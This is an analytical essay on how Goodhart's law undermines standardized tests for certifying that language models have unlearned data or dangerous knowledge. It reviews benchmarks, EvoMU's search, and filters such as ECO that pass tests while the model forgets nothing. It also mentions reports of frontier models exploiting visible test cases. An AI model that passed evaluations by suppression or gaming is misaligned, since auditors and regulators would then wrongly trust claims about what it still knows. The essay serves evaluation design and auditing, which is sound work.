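# Goodhart's law and the standardized tests used to certify unlearning

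## What unlearning tests measure and what a certificate would claim

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer has certain knowledge or no longer reflects certain training data. Interest in it grew out of privacy law. According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), engineers and policymakers have looked to it since about 2016 as a way to honour the "right to be forgotten" in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) when a model has already learned from somebody's data. Other uses followed, such as removing a copyrighted novel from a chatbot, or removing knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon.

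A developer may have to convince an outsider that a model has unlearned something, and the obvious way is a standardized test with a pass mark. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it. Unlearning tests seem especially vulnerable to this. An ordinary exam is hard to pass without the knowledge it covers, but a model passes an unlearning test by failing questions on the subject it was meant to forget, which it can do for many reasons besides ignorance.

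### Removal and suppression

A language model holds what it has learned in its parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts together. Nobody can find the numbers that hold one fact and delete them like a row in a database. Developers can therefore aim for removal, which means the knowledge is gone from the model, or suppression, which means it is still there but does not show in ordinary answers. They can suppress knowledge by training the model to refuse, for instance, or by putting a filter between the model and the user.

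Most companies used suppression in 2025. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) summarises a July 2025 meeting between academic experts and data protection regulators. The experts agreed that methods which retrain a model or edit its parameters were mainly a research subject, and that most developers relied on filters.

Removing data from the training set also does not guarantee that a model cannot produce related content. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because people had taken photographs at places like Disney World and licensed them. Text models can similarly infer facts that no document contains and that nobody could therefore have deleted. If one document mentions that Lucy will be at John's house on Saturday and another gives John's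 address, a model can work out the address where Lucy will be.

### The retrained model as a yardstick

Deleting training data from a model has a clear standard of success. The training data is split into a forget set, which the model must forget, and a retain set, which is everything else. Unlearning has worked if the altered model behaves like a retrained model, which is one trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Researchers call unlearning exact when the two models match perfectly and approximate when a small gap is allowed.

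Chance plays a part in training (the order in which the examples arrive, for one thing), so the definitions compare probabilities. In the version that Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, describe as widely used, every set of possible outcomes S has to satisfy

Pr(U ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(R ∈ S) + δ

and the same with U and R exchanged. Here U is the unlearned model, R is the retrained one, and ε and δ are small numbers. If both are zero, no test can tell the two apart.

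Membership inference can check such a claim by testing whether a model's behaviour reveals that a given text was in its training data. The test relies on models often being unusually confident on texts they were trained on. Suppose that δ is zero, and that the test reports a deleted text as "seen in training" for 60% of unlearned models and 20% of retrained ones. The ratio is 3, so e^ε is at least 3 and ε is at least about 1.1, which means the unlearned models are far from indistinguishable from the retrained ones. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) presents a tool that uses membership inference to compute lower bounds on ε. A high lower bound shows that a method has failed, but a low one is much weaker evidence that it worked, since a better test might raise the bound.

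Hardly any outsiders will have a retrained version of a large language model to compare with. Retraining from scratch means paying for all the training again, possibly once for every batch of deletion requests. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that outside auditors cannot access proprietary training data. Even the developer may struggle to say what belongs in the forget set because, as Gray and Smith note, one person's address can be written in many ways, and each copy has to be found.

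Some methods could, in theory, achieve exact unlearning with less computation than full retraining. The best known, SISA, splits the training data into separate portions and trains a small model on each, so a deletion request requires retraining only one of them. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, judge it rarely practical for modern language models, because the developer has to build the whole training process around it from the start and store far more during training. A single retrained model is also an imprecise standard for comparison. Google Research has pointed out that two models trained from scratch on the same data can produce different outputs, so a difference between an unlearned model and the retrained one is not necessarily a trace of the deleted data.

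### Tests by question

Researchers have mostly resorted to testing unlearning by asking the model questions. In *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) divide the usual benchmark into a target model, optional forget and retain data for the unlearning method to use, two groups of test questions, and metrics for scoring the answers. Sometimes the benchmark also includes extra data to teach the model the material it will later have to forget. The terms "forget set" and "retain set" now also refer to the two groups of questions. After unlearning, the model should do badly on the forget questions and as well as before on the retain questions.

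Four benchmarks come up again and again in this literature.

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | What the test measures | Comparison with a retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Some of 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers | How probable the model finds the true answer against false ones | Yes |
| WMDP | Expert knowledge of use in biological, chemical or cyber attacks | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | No |
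| MUSE | Selected training texts | Six criteria, including word-for-word recall, recall of content and membership inference | Yes, for membership inference |
| RWKU | Facts about 200 real celebrities | Fill-in-the-blank and open questions, membership inference, adversarial prompts | No |

TOFU can compare an unlearned model with a retrained one because its makers teach the model about the invented authors in a short extra round of training, which they can repeat with some of those authors left out. But Yoon and colleagues cite later papers that run TOFU without the retrained model and count unlearning as a success when the model stops giving the reference answer.

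Thaker and colleagues found that 82% of the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 in a public list used forget and retain questions. Five benchmarks made up almost half of the evaluations: TOFU, WMDP, a data extraction challenge called TDEC, the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and "Who's Harry Potter?", which tests whether a model has forgotten the novels. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31% of the papers. These shares are rough because they reflect what the list's maintainers chose to include, but they are large enough to show that a method's reputation can depend on very few sets of questions.

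The papers that introduced the benchmarks urge caution. The WMDP paper warns that testing on its benchmark alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning". The Harry Potter paper concedes that its method "could potentially be blind to more adversarial means of extracting information". Thaker and colleagues found that several papers still evaluate unlearning only on WMDP, and they report that most papers using these benchmarks cite them uncritically as measures of success.

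### The inference behind a certificate

A certificate would involve three parties. The developer trains the model, applies an unlearning method and wants approval for the result. The auditor, an outside body, runs a certification suite, which is a fixed set of probes (single test questions, prompts or measurements), metrics and pass marks. The regulator relies on the auditor's finding, perhaps to close a deletion complaint or to allow a release. Somebody must first write down the scope, a description of what the model must forget. The developer has to know the scope in order to remove the right material.

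The regulator's reasoning then runs as follows:

1. This model passed this suite.
2. A model that still had the knowledge would very probably have failed it.
3. Therefore the knowledge is gone.

The auditor observes only the first step. On a suite of four-option virology questions, blind guessing earns 25%. If a model that used to score 70% now scores 26%, it may have lost the knowledge, or it may have learned to answer at random whenever four options follow a question about viruses. The score is the same in both cases, and the second step assumes that the latter kind of model is rare. That assumption may be fair for a model whose developer never saw the suite or cared about it. It is much less safe when the developer tried a dozen methods and kept whichever passed, and Thaker and colleagues have already found methods fitted to the benchmarks' own questions.

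Different tests also do not reliably agree. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, cite work in which a model meets one criterion for successful unlearning but fails another. They conclude that, without a standard framework, a provider can run several checks and show the regulator only the favourable ones. Having an auditor run a fixed suite of tests would prevent this, but it would also give every developer the same known target.

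### What "gone" should mean

Even a sound inference that a model has unlearned something depends on what "unlearning" means, and researchers disagree about that. Yoon and colleagues, who presented their paper at the ICML conference in July 2026, want to reserve the term for cases where the developer names a precise forget set and produces a model that is at least approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without it. They would use other names, such as alignment, suppression or editing, for training a model to refuse, making certain phrases less likely or overwriting a fact.

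They argue first that the broader targets have no natural boundary. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, may it still say that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital? That is a policy decision, which the training data cannot settle. They also point out that a skill can remain after the examples that taught it are forgotten. A company might train a model on another firm's worked mathematics solutions without permission and later have to unlearn them. If the model refuses those exact problems, it will pass a test that uses only those problems as its forget set. But if it still solves new problems better than a model that never saw the solutions, the company is still benefiting from them.

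Yoon and colleagues consider some serious objections. One is that the harm in many deployments comes from exposure, so a model that reliably does not output the information might be good enough. They agree when the goal is only to control outputs, but not when the influence of the data itself matters or forgetting has to survive later changes to the model. Another objection is that nobody can retrain a frontier model for comparison. They reply that a developer can specify a substitute, such as a copy saved before the forget data was introduced, or make a more modest claim. The most awkward case is a retrained model that still answers the forget questions because the same facts appear elsewhere in the permitted data. Yoon and colleagues accept that a correctly unlearned model should then answer them too.

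Bogen and colleagues accept the wider usage but insist that removal and suppression are separate goals, and that the relevant law determines which one counts. They suspect that suppression is often what interested parties really want. They also advise regulators to ask for reasonable best efforts, because they doubt that any unlearning method will achieve full compliance.

Whether a model passes can depend on whether the certificate covers data deletion or non-disclosure. For example, a person might ask a developer to remove a web page with her phone number from its training data, when the number also appears in a public directory that the developer is allowed to use. A model retrained without the page might still recite the number, so it would pass as data deletion but fail as non-disclosure. The original model with a good filter would get the opposite results. A certificate that said only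 "unlearned" would not show which standard either model had met.

The narrow definition is better for a deletion request because it at least makes clear what would prove the claim wrong. It is little help with dangerous knowledge, where no list of documents defines what to forget. Bogen and colleagues observe that an ordinary school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules. A certificate for forgetting dangerous knowledge would have to rely on a written scope and on tests of what people can get out of the model, and those tests are the most vulnerable to Goodhart's law.

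### No official test so far

As of December 2026, no law, standard or official body appears to prescribe a test for unlearning, though the firmest evidence for this is European and dates from the first half of the year. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, but Bogen and colleagues note that whether and how it applies to trained models is still under debate. In February, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a review of erasure in practice that draws on 32 authorities and replies from 764 organisations. It lists seven recurring problems, among them missing procedures and personal data left in back-ups, but none concerns unlearning in AI models. A draft ISO standard on deleting personal data expressly excludes deletion mechanisms and their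 reliability.

The closest thing to official guidance on testing is *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), from France's data protection authority, CNIL. It tells developers that in most cases they should attack their own models, using membership inference, attempts to make the model repeat its training data, and other methods. These attacks are meant to show that a model is anonymous, so that the GDPR does not apply to it. The guidance sets no test for whether an unlearning method worked, and it warns that resistance to one kind of attack does not imply resistance to another.

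CNIL and its partners are also developing software for such audits. It too checks whether someone can extract training data from a model. In CNIL's call for volunteers to test it, *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI) : Test de la librairie PANAME* (2026), they wrote that no unified framework yet existed for coding privacy tests, and they planned to publish the software in autumn 2026.

A certificate of unlearning is still a proposal, so nobody can yet study how developers behave when approval depends on one. The existing evidence comes from research benchmarks and contests, where the reward for a good score is a publication or a high ranking.

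## How working toward a pass mark separates the score from the forgetting

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily, but by 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Charles Goodhart recalls that oil prices and volatile interest rates could explain some of the breakdown, but that the relationships chosen as targets seemed to have deteriorated most. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he said that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" when people use it to control the outcome.

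Goodhart meant his law as a "humorous, throwaway line" with no theory behind it. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities. Goodhart's own version is milder because it describes only a tendency. In unlearning, Goodhart pressure is the tendency of a test score to lose its link with real forgetting once people work to improve the score.

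According to the encyclopedia entry, authorities that have set a target often want to show success, so they may tolerate manipulation when they notice it. A regulator that had announced a certification scheme could have the same motive.

### Four ways the link can break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind the law, using G for the true goal and M for the measure that stands in for it. A pass mark is a rule that accepts everything with M at or above a threshold c. For an unlearning certificate, G is how much the model has forgotten and M is its score on the test suite.

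Manheim and Garrabrant call the simplest mechanism regressional. The score is true forgetting plus chance error, so picking the highest-scoring model also favors errors that inflate the score. If a developer runs the same unlearning method twenty times with different random seeds and submits the best run, the submitted model will usually have forgotten less than its score suggests. They consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure.

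In the extremal type of Goodhart's law, the link between score and goal holds over the range where people first observed it and fails beyond that range. *EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) reports results that illustrate this on MUSE News, the part of the MUSE benchmark that uses BBC articles. A model retrained without the forget articles still scores 20.75 for word-for-word recall of them and 33.32 for recall of their content, presumably because news stories resemble each other. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to assign lower probability to the forget texts, reduces both scores to zero. But the model's score for recalling the articles it should have kept also falls to zero, compared with 53.79 for the retrained model. Lower recall of the forget articles therefore indicates more forgetting only down to about the retrained model's level, below which it can simply mean that the model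 is broken.

The causal type occurs when someone changes something that was correlated with the goal but did not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of how AI systems exploit a learned score, gives the example of answer length. If informative answers are both longer and better, a score may come to reward length, and selecting for length will produce long answers that are no better. In unlearning, a model that lacks a fact may reply "I don't know", and a developer can train a model that has the fact to reply the same way. Batorski and Swoboda tested one such method on TOFU-10%, which requires a model to forget 10% of TOFU's invented authors. The resulting model scored 0.98 out of 1 for keeping the true answers out of its replies, far above the retrained model's 0.62. Yet it gave those answers an average probability of 0.55, compared with the retrained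 model's 0.12.

Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial type involves a second party with its own goals. They illustrate it with a story, possibly a legend, in which the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. Similarly, a developer who wants a certificate could install a keyword filter or classifier that catches the suite's questions. The second party could even be the model itself, for instance if a developer used reinforcement learning to reward it for forgetting. *Scaling Laws* considered the models of 2022 too weak to manipulate a score deliberately. But *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on AI evaluation and safety, cites a report of frontier models that exploited visible test cases instead of completing their tasks.

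Ulurmak and Kurban also warn against diagnosing one of these mechanisms from symptoms alone. A suspiciously good unlearning score could come from luck, a broken model, a trained refusal or a filter, and finding out which takes further evidence.

### The best of 65 candidates

The regressional effect is easy to underestimate because it can occur without any trick or flawed question. The chemistry part of WMDP has 408 questions with four options each. Suppose a developer makes 65 candidate models, each of which would answer exactly 30% correctly on an endless supply of such questions. All of them have therefore forgotten equally much, and all still do better than the 25% expected from guessing.

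On any particular 408 questions, a candidate's score will differ from 30% by chance. The standard error, which is the typical size of the difference, is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 408) ≈ 0.023, or about 2.3 percentage points.

The lowest of 65 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.35 standard errors below the mean, so the best candidate should score around 30 − 2.35 × 2.27 ≈ 24.7%, just under the guessing rate. If the pass mark were 25%, each candidate would have about a 1.5% chance of passing, but there would be about a 60% chance that at least one of the 65 passed. The developer could submit that candidate in good faith, but it would score 30% on average on 408 fresh questions.

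Assuming independent errors overstates the effect of chance. The candidates all start from the same model and answer the same questions, so they will tend to get the same ones right. If the correlation between any two candidates' errors is ρ, the expected gain from selection is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the best candidate should score about 26.2%, and with 0.9 about 28.3%. A longer test also reduces the gain. With four times as many questions and independent errors, the best candidate should score about 27.3%.

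This kind of luck is also limited, since even the best of 1,000 independent candidates would score about 22.6%. Other gaps between score and goal have no such limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps occur. Pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal under what the paper calls a weak Goodhart's law, and harmful under a strong one. The strong version is more likely when the gaps have a long tail, meaning that some are rare but enormous. In an unlearning search, a long tail might come from the occasional candidate that fails every four-option question while keeping all its knowledge. Such a candidate could beat one that had really forgotten most of the subject, and a longer search would be more likely to find it.

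### Fraud, bad tests and real improvement

Goodhart pressure differs from fraud, in which a developer sends the auditor a different model from the one it sells or alters the results. An auditor can guard against fraud by running the suite itself on the model that customers use. This would not help with the 65 candidates, because the developer reported the actual score of the model it sells.

A test that is invalid from the start can mislead even when nobody has tried to beat it. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined unlearning benchmarks for models that handle both images and text. Most of these benchmarks involve teaching the model facts in a short extra round of training and then trying to remove them. Chew and colleagues ran the same unlearning method on real faces and landmarks and on invented ones. Knowledge of the invented ones collapsed within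 the first pass through the data, while knowledge of the real ones faded much more slowly. A benchmark of invented facts would therefore exaggerate how well the method removes what a model learned in its original training.

A Goodhart effect requires a measure that was informative until someone optimized it. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) introduces one such measure, J-Access, a diagnostic of how accessible leftover knowledge is after unlearning. J-Access worked as an independent check, but optimizing it suppressed the signal without really deleting the knowledge, and may have made the knowledge easier to recover.

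Finally, a score may improve because the model has forgotten more. Selecting the candidate with the best score often selects for some real forgetting, since candidates in practice differ by more than chance. In the WMDP example, if the candidates' true accuracies varied as much as their chance errors do, on average half of the winner's lead over the other candidates would be real forgetting. If the true accuracies varied much more than the chance errors, nearly all of the lead would be real.

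### EvoMU, an automated search for a better score

Batorski and Swoboda's EvoMU automates the whole process of working toward a benchmark score. Most unlearning methods train the model a little further with an unlearning loss, a formula whose value training is meant to reduce. The value should rise when the model assigns higher probability to answers it should forget, and fall when it assigns higher probability to answers it should retain. Researchers usually design these formulas by hand, but in EvoMU a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, writes them as short Python functions and sets the length of training.

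The language model first generates ten losses. The system applies each one to a copy of the target model, runs the benchmark, and computes a selection score that weights forgetting and general usefulness equally. It then gives the language model the five best losses, with their training curves and full benchmark results, and prompts it for five refinements of each. The best three of those 25 get ten refinements each, for a total of 65 losses. A run takes 10 to 20 hours on two graphics processors.

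The benchmark therefore guides both how new candidates are written and which ones are chosen. The language model is instructed to push harder on forgetting if the forgetting metrics are weak, and to protect the retained material if usefulness drops. This search is much more powerful than picking the luckiest of 65 equal models, and it can find weaknesses in the test as well as real improvements.

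EvoMU's scores on TOFU are very good. Three of them measure forgetting on a scale from 0 to 1: how little the replies overlap with the true answers, how improbable the model finds those answers, and how hard they are to extract with specially worded prompts. When the model had to forget 5% of the authors, EvoMU scored 1.00, 0.99 and 0.97. Its general usefulness was 0.65, compared with 0.62 for the original model and 0.58 for the best rival method. That 0.65 matches the highest of five runs that Batorski and Swoboda made with different random seeds, which averaged 0.63, so even this score may reflect a little selection. They write that EvoMU has the highest usefulness on TOFU-10%, but their results give it 0.58 and an older method, gradient difference, 0.59. But gradient difference had forgotten far less.

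On WMDP's biology questions, EvoMU cut accuracy from 73% to 25%, the rate expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell from 65% to 53%. SimNPO, an established loss function, also cut biology accuracy to 25%, but it lowered MMLU accuracy further, to 44%.

Batorski and Swoboda suspected that the search might be fitting each benchmark. To check, they applied the loss it found on TOFU-5% elsewhere without changing it.

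| Measure | Retrained model | Loss found on that benchmark | Loss carried over from TOFU-5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU-10%: keeping true answers out of replies (higher means more forgetting) | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| TOFU-10%: general usefulness (higher is better) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| WMDP: accuracy on biology questions (lower means more forgetting) | Not available | 25% | 33% |
| WMDP: accuracy on MMLU (higher is better) | Not available | 53% | 62% |
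| MUSE News: word-for-word recall (lower means more forgetting) | 20.75 | 18.56 | 42.24 |
| MUSE News: recall of content (lower means more forgetting) | 33.32 | 51.24 | 64.19 |
| MUSE News: membership inference (0 matches the retrained model) | 0 | 4.38 | −99.78 |
| MUSE Books: word-for-word recall (lower means more forgetting) | 14.30 | 0.00 | 40.01 |

The loss carried over well to TOFU-10% and largely to WMDP, where the model forgot less but preserved more. It did badly on both parts of MUSE. Batorski and Swoboda think the first two results are evidence "against simple benchmark overfitting", and they attribute the failure on MUSE to its different task, which tests memory of long texts. That is plausible, because a loss can suit one kind of material better than another without exploiting a flaw in the test.

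The two successes are weaker evidence than they look, though. TOFU-10% uses the same invented authors, question style and metrics as TOFU-5%. The success on WMDP has a simple explanation in the formulas. Let f be the average log-probability that the model gives to the forget answers, and r the same for the retain answers. Apart from terms that stay constant during training, the loss found on TOFU-5% is

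1.2f − r

and the loss found on WMDP is

1.5f − r.

The two searches found almost the same formula, so the first loss was unlikely to fail completely on the second benchmark. The match is mildly encouraging because it suggests that the formula suits more than one dataset. But the same formula defines gradient difference, which Batorski and Swoboda include among the older methods that EvoMU beats. On these two benchmarks, the gains probably came from better choices of weight, training length or other set-up details, rather than from a new kind of loss.

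The EvoMU paper reports results for 48 settings of SimNPO on TOFU-10%, run to see whether tuning alone could explain the gains, and concludes that even the best remained well below EvoMU. But one of those settings almost perfectly matches the retrained model, which never saw the data to be forgotten. It scored 0.62, 0.88 and 0.92 on the three forgetting measures and 0.58 on usefulness, while the retrained model scored 0.62, 0.88 and 0.94, with 0.59 on usefulness. EvoMU scored 0.96, 1.00 and 0.97, with 0.58 on usefulness, so its advantage lies almost entirely beyond the retrained model's scores. The selection score rewards this overshoot because it treats more failure on the forget questions as always better. For anyone who takes the retrained model as the goal, this is an extremal Goodhart effect.

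WMDP raises a more basic problem because, according to the appendix, its biology questions are both the forget set and the test of forgetting. Batorski and Swoboda describe no questions held back for testing. By their account, the same questions were used to train the model to fail, to help choose the winning loss and to measure the final accuracy of 25%. This figure cannot show whether the model would fail new questions on the same biology. Carrying the loss over from TOFU doesn't show this either, because it tests whether a method works on other material, while a certificate would concern what one particular model still knows.

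Batorski and Swoboda themselves warn that "benchmark-driven optimization can give misleading confidence" if the metrics miss the threats a model faces in real use.

### When a better score means better forgetting

Tuning on the forget set has a reasonable defence, even though models in most of machine learning should not be tuned on their test data. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), which presents a common framework for comparing unlearning methods, argues that because the task in TOFU and MUSE is to erase a known forget set, developers may check the model against that set repeatedly until the model has forgotten it. The paper leaves open whether the metrics used to choose a model must differ from those used to rank it.

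The defence holds only when the forget set contains everything the model should forget. Chew and colleagues accept that testing on the training data may be adequate for a particular password or credit card number, where the target is an exact string. But a model that should forget Tokyo Tower has to fail on photographs from angles it did not see during unlearning, and WMDP's biology questions are likewise only a sample of a much larger body of knowledge.

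Chew and colleagues measured the difference by splitting both the forget set and the retain set into one part for unlearning and one for testing. In their main example, the model seemed to have forgotten more and retained more on the data used for unlearning than on the held-out data. The gap was much larger for questions that included an image than for text-only questions.

Their experiments also support the case for benchmarks. A method called SCRUB cut one model's accuracy on held-out image questions about the forget concepts from 88.8% to 3.1%, while accuracy on the retained concepts fell only from 86.7% to 84.1%. This is real progress by a demanding standard, although the model still answered 41% of text-only questions about the forgotten concepts. Chew and colleagues also found that methods need individual tuning before anybody can compare them fairly, so a ban on tuning toward a score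 would make good methods look useless. At one learning rate (the size of the steps in training), a method called RMU clearly beat another called KL Min, but at a rate five times higher KL Min won by a wide margin.

Some, but not all, of the leading entries in a 2023 NeurIPS unlearning contest also did well on a second dataset. In EvoMU, the first round of proposals included losses that would have made the model more likely to give the answers it was meant to forget, and these were eliminated using the benchmark. Batorski and Swoboda also retrained three unlearned models on a fifth of the WMDP forget set for 1,000 steps. The models unlearned with SimNPO and a related method, NPO, soon regained their accuracy. The EvoMU model's accuracy barely changed for about 800 steps, but all three models ended at similar levels. EvoMU's search had not selected for resistance to retraining, so this delay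 is better evidence of an improvement than the 25% score, even though the forgetting did not last.

Telling real progress from a Goodhart effect requires a second measurement that the developer did not use for tuning. If the forgetting is improving, the known score and the second measurement should improve roughly together. If the second stalls or gets worse while the known score keeps rising, the extra effort is improving the test score but not the forgetting. The number of candidates the developer tried also matters, and only a full record of the failed attempts would reveal it.

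The choice of second measurement depends on why the auditor suspects the score is misleading. Fresh questions of the same type will expose a model that was selected for a lucky score or has learned to fail particular items. To catch a model that fails all four-option questions on biology, the auditor has to ask in another form or test how quickly a little further training brings the answers back. Comparison with a model retrained without the target data, where one exists, will show whether a method has lowered scores more than leaving out the data would have.

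EvoMU would be a convenient place to try this. Batorski and Swoboda could hide half of the WMDP biology questions from both the unlearning and the search, then measure the best candidate's accuracy on the hidden half after 10, 35 and 65 attempts. If accuracy kept falling on both halves, the later attempts would have improved the forgetting. If it levelled off on the hidden half after the first ten attempts but kept falling on the visible half, they would mostly have been fitting the test.

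## How test items, format and structure leak into the method

Hiding half of the WMDP biology questions from EvoMU's search would keep those questions from the developer, but not everything about them. The developer would still know that every question offers four options, and that the questions to fail and the questions to pass come from two separate collections. Leakage means that knowledge of this sort, about the test rather than the subject, reaches the developer or the unlearning method. It can concern:

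- the items, when the developer has the test questions or trains the model on them;
- the format, when the developer knows what the questions look like, such as four options or a standard opening line;
- the structure, when the developer knows how the suite fits together, and above all that forget and retain questions never overlap.

### Why leaked questions are hard to notice

A leaked question in an ordinary benchmark helps the model answer correctly, so researchers can check whether the model recites the question's wording or does much better on published questions than on new ones of the same difficulty. In an unlearning test, the developer can use a leaked question to suppress the right answer. The model then refuses or gets the question wrong, as it would if it had really forgotten. An auditor who searches the replies for memorised answers will find none, and may take that as evidence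 that the unlearning worked.

New questions of the same type can expose leaked items, and a change of format can expose a model that fails every four-option question. But both checks may miss a method that sorts questions by subject and blocks the forbidden ones. Such a method can do well in any format, as long as no question mixes forbidden and permitted subjects.

*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) tried to detect suppression without a retrained model for comparison, using a statistical screen on held-out data. The screen wrongly rejected a properly retrained model in 1 of 45 cases. It caught 35 of 45 cases of suppression that depends on which entity a question is about. The whole set of tests missed 12 of 45 cases of suppression that lowers some of the model's output scores by a fixed amount.

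### A filter that passes TOFU

TOFU shows how little a developer may need to know about a test. Each of its question-and-answer pairs is about one invented author, and nearly all include the author's full name. Thaker and colleagues therefore left the model unchanged and added a filter that searches the question and the model's reply for the names of the authors to be forgotten. If the filter finds one, it replaces the reply with "I'm sorry, I can't answer that."

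The filter scored 1.0 out of 1 on the forget questions when the task was to forget 1% or 5% of the authors. It scored 0.997 when the task was to forget 10%, missing one of 400 questions, a pair that contained only a surname. It did not damage answers about the remaining authors, real writers or general facts.

A developer has to know whom a model should forget, so giving the method the names is not a leak. The filter scores near-perfectly because TOFU's items regularly use full, correctly spelled names, a pattern a developer would discover by reading the items. Outside the test, people use surnames, misspell names, or ask about "the novelist born in Astana in 1952".

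A full run of TOFU would have revealed a problem. One of its metrics, the truth ratio, compares the probabilities of false and true answers. The filter gives any answer containing a blocked name a probability of zero, which makes the ratio undefined. Thaker and colleagues also note that a fixed refusal is not what a retrained model would produce.

A subtler filter can avoid both problems. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ECO, which also leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A small classifier estimates whether each prompt falls within the forget scope. Prompts outside it go through unchanged. For prompts within it, the system corrupts the embeddings, the lists of numbers the model uses to represent words, so that the model in effect answers a garbled question. The developers tune the strength of the corruption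 until the answers score about the same as those of a model never trained on the data.

Liu and colleagues trained the classifier on TOFU's entire forget set, following the benchmark's practice, and it made no errors. One variant of ECO produced truth ratios that a statistical test could barely distinguish from those of the retrained model. TOFU's strictest comparison therefore does not rule out a filter in front of a model that has forgotten nothing.

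Other researchers claimed success on the same questions they had used for training. Thaker and colleagues found this in papers that used the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, even though it comes with a separate set of test questions.

### ECO and the topic line

ECO's results on WMDP looked even better. Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell from 64.2% to 24.7% on biology and from 43.1% to 24.4% on cybersecurity, while its accuracy on MMLU stayed at 58.9%. One would expect an unchanged MMLU score if the classifier sorted the two sets of questions perfectly, because every MMLU question would then reach the model unaltered.

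Thaker and colleagues examined how the classifier in the first version of the paper did this. The testing software adds a line to every question that introduces multiple-choice questions about a named topic. For the MMLU questions in the retain set, the topic was generally something like "college biology", while the WMDP topics did not include the word "college". The classifier had learned to sort by this line, and when Thaker and colleagues removed it, accuracy dropped to 37%, worse than guessing.

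Held-out questions had not revealed the problem, because the same software had formatted them and the training questions. In one set of results, Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on 397 WMDP questions, a tenth of the total, and it made no mistakes on the other 3,571. Many of their retain examples had no topic, so they had added 285 that did, to stop the classifier from sorting by whether a topic was present. The classifier could still sort by how the topic was worded.

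The revised version of the paper trains the WMDP classifier only on synthetic questions and uses the real ones only for evaluation. This prevents the items from leaking. The format could still leak, depending on how closely the synthetic questions follow the real template.

Thaker and colleagues also built a classifier by adding a simple yes-or-no output to the language model LLaMA-2-7B. They first trained it on the articles that WMDP supplies for unlearning, but it sorted the test questions no better than chance, probably because scraped articles look so unlike exam questions. So they trained it on half of the test questions instead and kept the other half for testing. The table compares the result with RMU, the unlearning method introduced with WMDP, which scrambles the model's internal processing of material it is meant to forget.

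| Test | Original model | RMU | Classifier, all questions | Classifier, held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology (lower means more forgetting) | 63.7% | 31.2% | 32.8% | 31.7% |
| WMDP cybersecurity (lower means more forgetting) | 44.0% | 28.2% | 40.5% | 39.8% |
| WMDP chemistry (lower means more forgetting) | 45.8% | 45.8% | 38.2% | 34.8% |
| MMLU virology (higher is better) | 52.4% | 25.9% | 50.0% | 49.4% |
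| MMLU, all subjects (higher is better) | 58.1% | 57.1% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| MT-Bench, open conversation (higher is better) | 7.33 | 7.10 | 6.45 | 6.45 |

The classifier roughly matched RMU on biology, beat it on chemistry and did far less harm to virology. It also worked at least as well on the held-out half of the questions as on the full set, which by the usual standard of machine learning shows that it had not simply memorised them. However, it depended on access to questions in the test's own format, since training on articles about the same subjects had failed. It also lowered MT-Bench scores more than RMU did, possibly because a classifier trained only on exam questions misclassifies ordinary requests like those in MT-Bench. Thaker and colleagues report the result "with caution" and suggest that a company could collect suitable training examples from its real users after release.

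### Questions that mix the two sides

Both classifiers benefit from the structure of the test, in which every question belongs entirely to the forget set or entirely to the retain set. Real requests don't always divide this way. Thaker and colleagues tested prompts that involve both sets.

The first test joined pairs of TOFU questions into one prompt. One such prompt asked for the names of two authors: one born in Astana on a certain date, whom the model should have forgotten, and one born in Accra, whom it should still know. The retrained model behaved as desired, offering only a vague remark about historical fiction for the first author and naming the second correctly. A model unlearned with preference optimization, which trains it to prefer answers like "I don't know", refused the whole prompt. ECO let the whole prompt through, and the model named both authors.

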